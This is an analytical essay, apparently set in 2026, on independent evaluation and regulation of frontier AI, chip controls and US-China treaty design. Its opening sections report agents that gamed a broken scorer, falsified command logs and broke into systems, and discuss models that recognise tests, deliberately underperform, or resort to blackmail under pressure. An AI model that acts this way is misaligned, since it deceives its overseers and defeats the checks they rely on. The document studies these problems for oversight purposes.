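METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was much shorter. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first allowed two days, then invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. It limited them to events between June 26 and July 13. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's planned remedies.

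The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An error in the test had made many of their tasks impossible, and the agents with those tasks looked for a way to fool the scoring program. OpenAI had said that its models were trying to get the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

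The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents made it look as if they had run a different command, though only on a small scale. So an evaluator cannot fully trust a log even if the company that supplies it is honest.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. Each person would have had to read about 72 a day to finish them in the six days. Mother Jones reports that they instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results Greenblatt later described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

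OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out. METR is now also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### Models that recognise a test

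A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and raised the concern that this effect had weakened the company's alignment tests, according to Pulse Augur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*.

The effect can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it thinks the work is real, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers then see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of tests, and the chance that 1,000 tests reveal nothing is

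0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

If the model recognised no tests, the chance would be about one in 23,000. Running 3,000 tests would lower the 37% to 5%, but no number of tests would help if the model recognised all of them.

A model could also stay under a capability limit by deliberately doing badly on the test. Larsen and colleagues suggest brief retraining to expose a faked perplexity score, and the same method might reveal this kind of underperformance.

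Tests can exaggerate danger too. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests of whether models scheme (covertly work against their developer) for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a well-known experiment in which Anthropic's researchers closed off a model's other options until it resorted to blackmail. Such a result shows what a model can do under pressure, but not how often it would do it.

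Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them study a model's internal computations as well as its answers. Those computations might reveal that a model has recognised a test even if its answers don't mention this. Goodfire's work at OpenAI uses this kind of access, but it is too recent to show whether the method is reliable.

Evaluators can also examine how models have behaved in ordinary use inside the company, where models encounter fewer signs of a test. Apollo's checks at OpenAI will include the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use.

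### Reports written for the regulator

Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that it is weaker than the company's own safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal use of its models, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Calvin is right, a state that fines companies only for breaking the framework they submitted could do nothing about unsafe internal use.

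Independent review can at least expose a weak argument. In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered poor evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty people have in estimating how much AI helps them. METR also thought the argument failed to account for a possible large acceleration of AI research. Six months later, it reported that such an acceleration was under way. METR (2026) was more favorable about the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, judging its evidence generally clear. METR's reviews are more credible because it has published both favorable and critical ones. But Anthropic had invited these reviews, and METR could not require the company to revise its reports.

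Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more structured approach, in which a developer makes specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. For example, evaluators can check the claim "training did not reward subversion" against the training data. Specific claims also make penalties for false statements more effective, because nobody can prove a vague statement false.

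Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra says companies' claims are too imprecise to verify and that no company's claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She proposes that evaluators form their own hypotheses and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and notice if an evaluator has been too friendly to the company. Cotra's approach seems better for finding problems the company has not thought of, while Apollo's is easier to turn into a legal duty.

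### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic pays its other embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, though The American Conservative described the deal as a $1 billion fee. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that standard, since it already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic says that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

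A payment from the client matters most when the evaluator has bad news. An evaluator who conceals a problem risks a penalty, while one who reports it risks losing the contract. If money is all that counts, honesty pays when

p × F > q × V

where *p* is the chance that someone discovers the concealment, *F* the penalty, *q* the chance that the client drops an evaluator over a critical report, and *V* the value of the remaining contract. Take a contract worth $5 million a year with four years left, so that *V* is $20 million. If a critical report has a 50% chance of ending it, honesty costs $10 million on average. With a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $100 million.

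The proposed remedies change different parts of this sum. Pooled funding, with an agency choosing the evaluators, would bring *q* close to zero. So would rotation under fixed terms that the client could neither end early nor renew. Licensing raises *F*, because an evaluator who loses a licence loses every client. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees company auditors. They also propose standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and audit firms.

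None of these remedies has a track record in frontier AI yet, but METR is a partial test of assessment without fees. Donations fund it, and its staff accept no payment from the companies they assess, although they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw.

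METR also needs companies to keep inviting it. Wijk and colleagues say they knew while writing their report that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They say this influenced some of their decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal right of access would remove that pressure, but pooled funding would not. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong suggested giving investigators access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and making it compulsory after serious incidents.

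### Figures that nobody outside can check

Even an independent evaluator may depend on numbers that the company has chosen and prepared. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI said it had since fixed the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

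One remedy is to let evaluators collect their own data. METR says that evaluators running independent experiments should ideally have access to a company's code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. They could then rerun an important measurement instead of relying on the company's figure. Readers of the public report would still have to trust the evaluators if the company redacted the result. Mowshowitz relays journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full acceleration report.

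Employees can also tell an evaluator which figures are misleading or which projects the company hasn't mentioned, but only if they can do so safely. METR has asked companies to allow private interviews. Apollo is not allowed to publish what it learns from employees at OpenAI unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

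OpenAI also recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. According to Mowshowitz, all three say the new terms make it easy for the company to hide things. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may discourage others from speaking frankly. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help, as would the rewards for informants that Scher suggests.

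### How much each level of audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for AI audits. At higher levels, auditors take less on trust, so an outsider can conclude more from the audit.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What an outsider can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information from the company | A particular system has certain properties, if that information is right | Best existing practice |
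| 2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | The company's safety practices as a whole match its claims, unless it has deceived the auditor | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | Still fewer assumptions | The same with more confidence, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Evidence strong enough to expose deception | The company has not misled the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

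METR's earliest work with AI companies hardly belongs on this scale. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it had too little access and a confidentiality agreement prevented it from disclosing its findings. METR's later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are roughly at the first level, and its embedded team may reach the second. OpenAI's four assessments examine some areas in depth but cover too little of the company to support a conclusion about its practices as a whole.

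Reporting duties can work at the first two levels because a company that files a false report faces penalties if the truth comes out. A capability limit shared by rivals needs more than reporting, since each company will suspect the others of hiding a model. Auditors working inside a company cannot yet rule out a hidden model, but such a model needs chips, so records of how the company used its chips could partly make up for what the auditors miss.

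Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and want each one to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. At the pace METR measured, Anthropic made as much progress during the 11-week assessment as it would have made in about 21 weeks at its earlier pace. Evaluators who stay at the company can update their findings as new models appear, but a team on a six-week contract cannot.

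## Whether the rules can hold across countries

A government can enforce rules only on companies within its jurisdiction. Chips can be shipped abroad and models can be copied abroad in minutes, so a rule in one country may simply move the activity to another. The severity of this problem depends on what the rule limits.

### What each rule needs from other governments

A compute cap needs the cooperation of every state with enough chips to break it, and a lower cap means more such states. At 40% utilization, performing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s, which would cost about $1 billion at 2025 prices. Performing 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes only 325 chips, costing about $10 million, which almost any government could afford. A small group of states might be able to enforce the higher cap alone, but the draft treaty's lower ceiling needs either nearly worldwide membership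 or tight control over who gets chips.

Companies can also use chips in other countries remotely. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that China has remote access to foreign computing equal to 1 million H100s this year and will have access to the equivalent of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A data center in Malaysia might belong to a Singaporean company and train a model for a Chinese one. The agreement has to make one of the three governments responsible for the training run, or each can leave it to the others.

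A capability limit needs a test that all sides trust. The hacking tests that President Trump ordered in June are classified, so American officials could hardly give them to a Chinese laboratory. The laboratory would be just as reluctant to send an unreleased model to Washington. Each country could use its own test, but then neither could tell whether the other's limit was equally strict.

Tiered reporting requires the least agreement. A country can adopt it alone and make foreign companies comply if they want to sell there, as the EU does. Other legislatures can then copy the law, as New York and Illinois largely copied California's. Regulators can also agree on mutual recognition, where each accepts reports or audits prepared for the other. But a developer that sells nothing in a country has little reason to obey its reporting rules.

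### One company, several Western regulators

Birch, a hypothetical company, has to report incidents to California, New York, Illinois and Brussels. It could send all four the same report if it always met the shortest deadline and used the broadest definition of an incident. It would then sometimes tell a state more than the law requires, which would do little harm. But a report written within 72 hours will contain more guesses than one written in 15 days, so Birch would have to send corrections.

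Recognizing reports filed with another regulator is harder when the two sets of rules differ in scope. Alder, the smaller company, must report to the EU but not to any American state, so the EU has no American report to accept. A regulator can accept reports made under stricter rules than its own, but it gains nothing by accepting reports made under more lenient ones. New York has the shorter deadline for many incidents and the EU covers more incidents, so neither can simply rely on reports made to the other.

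California's law lets the state accept an incident report made under a federal rule that is roughly as strict as its own, but Congress has not passed such a rule.

Audits raise a further problem because an Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed the law and its own framework, whereas an outside evaluator under the EU's Code of Practice assesses the model's risks. One team could do both jobs, but it would have to answer different questions for each. If every regulator relied on that team, they would also all miss whatever it missed. Aviation regulators learned this after largely relying on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes, European officials carried out their own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

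American companies would prefer a single national rule, and the preemption dispute is over whether federal law should override state laws to create one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and California's law remains in force.

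The argument for federal preemption is strongest where states impose conflicting duties, but the three frontier laws mostly impose the same ones. A weak federal law could also remove the only binding American rules and put little in their place. Under Amodei's version, states could exceed a federal minimum in most areas. This would avoid that danger but leave companies with several regulators.

The midterm elections make it difficult for Congress to pass either a strong AI law or one that overrides state laws. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, reports that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67, so a strong law that Trump opposed would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A bill overriding state laws would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, including at least 16 Democrats. Companies will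 probably still have to deal with the states for the next two years.

The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, wants California to act until Congress can. California could regulate the many developers based there, but the Constitution bars states from making treaties, so it could not offer China anything in return for similar limits.

### How far behind China is

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

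The gap in computing power is far larger. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, which had capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s in November. Epoch AI expects that capacity to equal 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment at China's Horinger data center, calculated how much heat it could remove, and estimated the site's power supply and number of chips from that. It then checked the power estimate against the electrical substation and backup generators. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. China has plenty of electricity, but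 its chips are less efficient, so a leading Chinese site would deliver only about 40% of the computation of an American one with the same power.

Horinger is only 7% the size of Colossus 2, but if Huawei used all of it for one training run at 40% utilization, the run would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days and 10^27 in about a year. If the US capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP, it therefore could not rely on China's chip shortage to keep Chinese developers below the same level. Horinger holds less than 2% of the compute available to China, which the Institute for Progress estimates at 4.6 million H100s this year and 8.8 million in 2027.

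About 65% of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips, which Chinese companies get through legal imports, smuggling and foreign cloud services. Huawei's own production this year is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia ships. Huawei's main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computation per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output of computing power.

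The United States has moved both to loosen and to tighten its controls on chip exports. Since January the government has considered licences for selling China the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. On November 16, the administration partly closed another route to China by requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, from HeadTopics, reports that American companies are exempt and that China has threatened countermeasures. Trump said the same week that China might be allowed to buy the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years.

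### Copying and open models

Chinese developers keep up partly by following closely behind American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this drafting, after the way cyclists ride behind one another to avoid the wind. Chinese developers distil American models, buy similar training material more cheaply, and use methods that American companies have already proven. Spies may also take secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States instead of six to seven.

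Most Chinese AI companies also publish their best models for anyone to download. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* notes that this makes the models popular worldwide but hard to profit from. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Openly released models weaken every national rule discussed so far. If the United States limits its own companies to some level of capability and a Chinese developer publishes a model above it, Americans can still download that model. Export controls do not fully solve this. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models reduce the compute needed to put AI to use. Chinese factories can therefore collect valuable industrial data without the best chips, even if export controls succeed in limiting training.

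### Would slowing at home surrender the lead?

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has said that with an American lead of six to nine months, "every month counts". On this view, a six-month American slowdown could let an authoritarian government build the most powerful AI first. Anthropic, which favours pacing, agrees that democracies must stay ahead, and says American technology has helped China keep up.

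The opposing argument is that a slowdown at home also slows whoever copies. American companies would have less capable models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. The AI Futures Project puts the present lead at four to eight months. If China needed a year to cover a six-month lead after a complete American stop, in line with the project's estimate, it would be advancing at about half the present American pace. Suppose it kept to that pace whatever the United States did. Then

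months until China draws level = 6 ÷ (0.5 − American pace)

where the American pace is a fraction of today's. A full stop gives 12 months, as assumed, and a quarter of today's pace gives 24. At half of today's pace or faster, China never draws level. The longer estimates are doubtful, because China's compute is growing quickly and its developers could still copy whatever the Americans released. But the formula shows why the size of the lead does not tell you how long a slowdown can last. As tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, put it, what matters is how much of China's capability is homegrown and how much comes from the United States. They would start with distillation, because it probably matters a great deal and companies can do something about it.

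The United States' compute advantage also gives it some room to accept limits that China does not. The AI Futures Project's floors could cut the share of American compute used for capability research from 50% to 5%. If Chinese companies made no cut, a 16-fold American advantage would shrink to 1.6-fold. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on compute or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

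Delaying the release of finished models should reduce the American lead less than slowing their development would. Suppose Chinese developers save six months by following American companies, and American companies hold every new model back for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then have to wait six months longer to learn from each model, so the gap between the best models on sale may hardly change. The American companies' internal models would keep improving, so a release delay would do little about the danger from them.

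Slowing down might even lengthen America's lead over China if companies used the time to improve security. The AI Futures Project thinks no American company could currently stop a determined government from stealing its models. If so, China may also obtain any superhuman system that an American company races to build.

The case for a temporary slowdown therefore seems stronger than Sacks's remark suggests, but it depends on untested estimates. If the United States stopped completely and China could advance on its own at 80% of the American pace, China would close a six-month gap in seven and a half months. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China came close. That would work only if the US government noticed in time and was willing to resume a race it had just called too dangerous. A domestic slowdown can provide perhaps a year of extra time, while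 the project thinks an agreement with China could provide several years or even decades.

### The September hotline

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI between the United States and China and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what counts as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

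A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American developer's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Washington would have to explain quickly what had happened, and it could do so only if the developer had told it.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other. American companies must report incidents to individual states, under laws that probably would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. California's 15-day deadline is also far too long for a crisis between nuclear powers. A federal requirement to report within hours would make the hotline much more useful, and Wiblin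 thinks mandatory incident reporting to Congress might win enough votes to survive a veto.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included the agreement. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

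### How long an agreement should last

If the politics changed, negotiators would have to decide how an agreement ends. Finke examined this in July 2026 for a limit on training compute signed by China and the NATO countries. He surveyed eight earlier agreements, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None specifies what must be achieved for the whole treaty to end. They mostly set a duration or describe how a dissatisfied member may leave.

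Finke then graded seven conditions for relaxing the limit on four criteria, in order of importance: how accurately each would track the real risk, how much sovereignty it would leave members, whether members could verify it, and whether it had worked before. The last column below combines his grades into a rough score, counting high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, and weighting the criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order. Finke does not add up his grades, so the scores are only illustrative.

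| Limit relaxes when | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent | Score out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 23 |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low | 21 |
| A fixed period ends | Low | Medium | High | High | 19 |
| Never, unless all members consent | Medium | Low | High | Medium | 19 |
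| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low | 18 |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium | 17 |
| A later body sets the condition | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium | None |

Of the conditions compared for raising the limit, progress in preparedness rates best, but nobody can yet define how much progress is enough, so Finke recommends combining several conditions. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

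Finke bases his plan on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. AI moves too fast to wait for limits, so Finke would impose them first and then settle the conditions for lifting them. A member that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed condition until the five years were over.

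Members could also withdraw with four months' notice after an extraordinary event. Finke intends this for a case where an outsider suddenly acquires enough chips to match the limit. No frontier data center has yet been built in less than about four months, so members would have time to leave before the outsider overtook them. If no outsider could do this, he would leave the clause out because of what happened with earlier treaties. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many countries still dispute North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

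Four months protects members from an outsider better than it protects them from each other, because a member that leaves already has its data centers. The day after its withdrawal notice expired, it could use a site like Horinger to pass the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours. The AI Futures Project also worries about this kind of overhang and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to data centers.

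Finke concentrates on when to raise the ceiling, but algorithmic progress loosens it even if the number stays the same. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, the same ceiling would be about 180 times looser after five years. The organisation would need the power to lower the ceiling as well as raise it, and members may find that harder to accept than a fixed number.

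### Why an outsider would join

Amodei would begin with allies, though he says the steps of his plan need not come strictly in order. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the June version of his plan as an alliance protected by supply chains and export controls. Member countries would get secure access to chips and advanced models, which gives a country with no chip industry a good reason to join. The alliance could also start without waiting for China.

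China can make a competing offer. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times, and its open models are free to download. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that a global danger needs a body with authority beyond one alliance. It proposes a United Nations process on verification that would give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards. Those countries would gain influence over rules that are otherwise written without them. However, a UN process is likely to be slow, and the states with the most chips need it least.

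An inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency would offer a more concrete exchange. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agency could offer computing power, safe models or help with security to countries that admitted its inspectors. About 190 countries have joined the treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. The treaty also largely exempts the recognised nuclear powers from the inspections it requires of others, but an AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China first, because they have most of the dangerous models.

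A treaty could instead make access to chips depend on membership. The few companies that make advanced chips are in the United States or in countries with close ties to it, so members could refuse to supply anyone who stayed outside. A country like Brazil or Malaysia would then have to choose between joining and having its chips inspected, or staying out and getting very few. The coalition proposed by Scher and colleagues would also let people keep using current AI applications that are safe, so countries would give up less by joining.

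China is the most important outsider, but the offer would tempt it less because it has its own chip industry. Chinese commentators also say foreign restrictions only push their companies toward self-sufficiency. But if Epoch AI's projection is right, Huawei will still be far behind Nvidia in 2028, so Beijing would greatly value a reliable supply of better chips. Wiblin thinks stricter export controls would strengthen America's position in negotiating an AI treaty. By the same reasoning, selling H200s to China without asking for limits in return leaves the United States with less to offer later.
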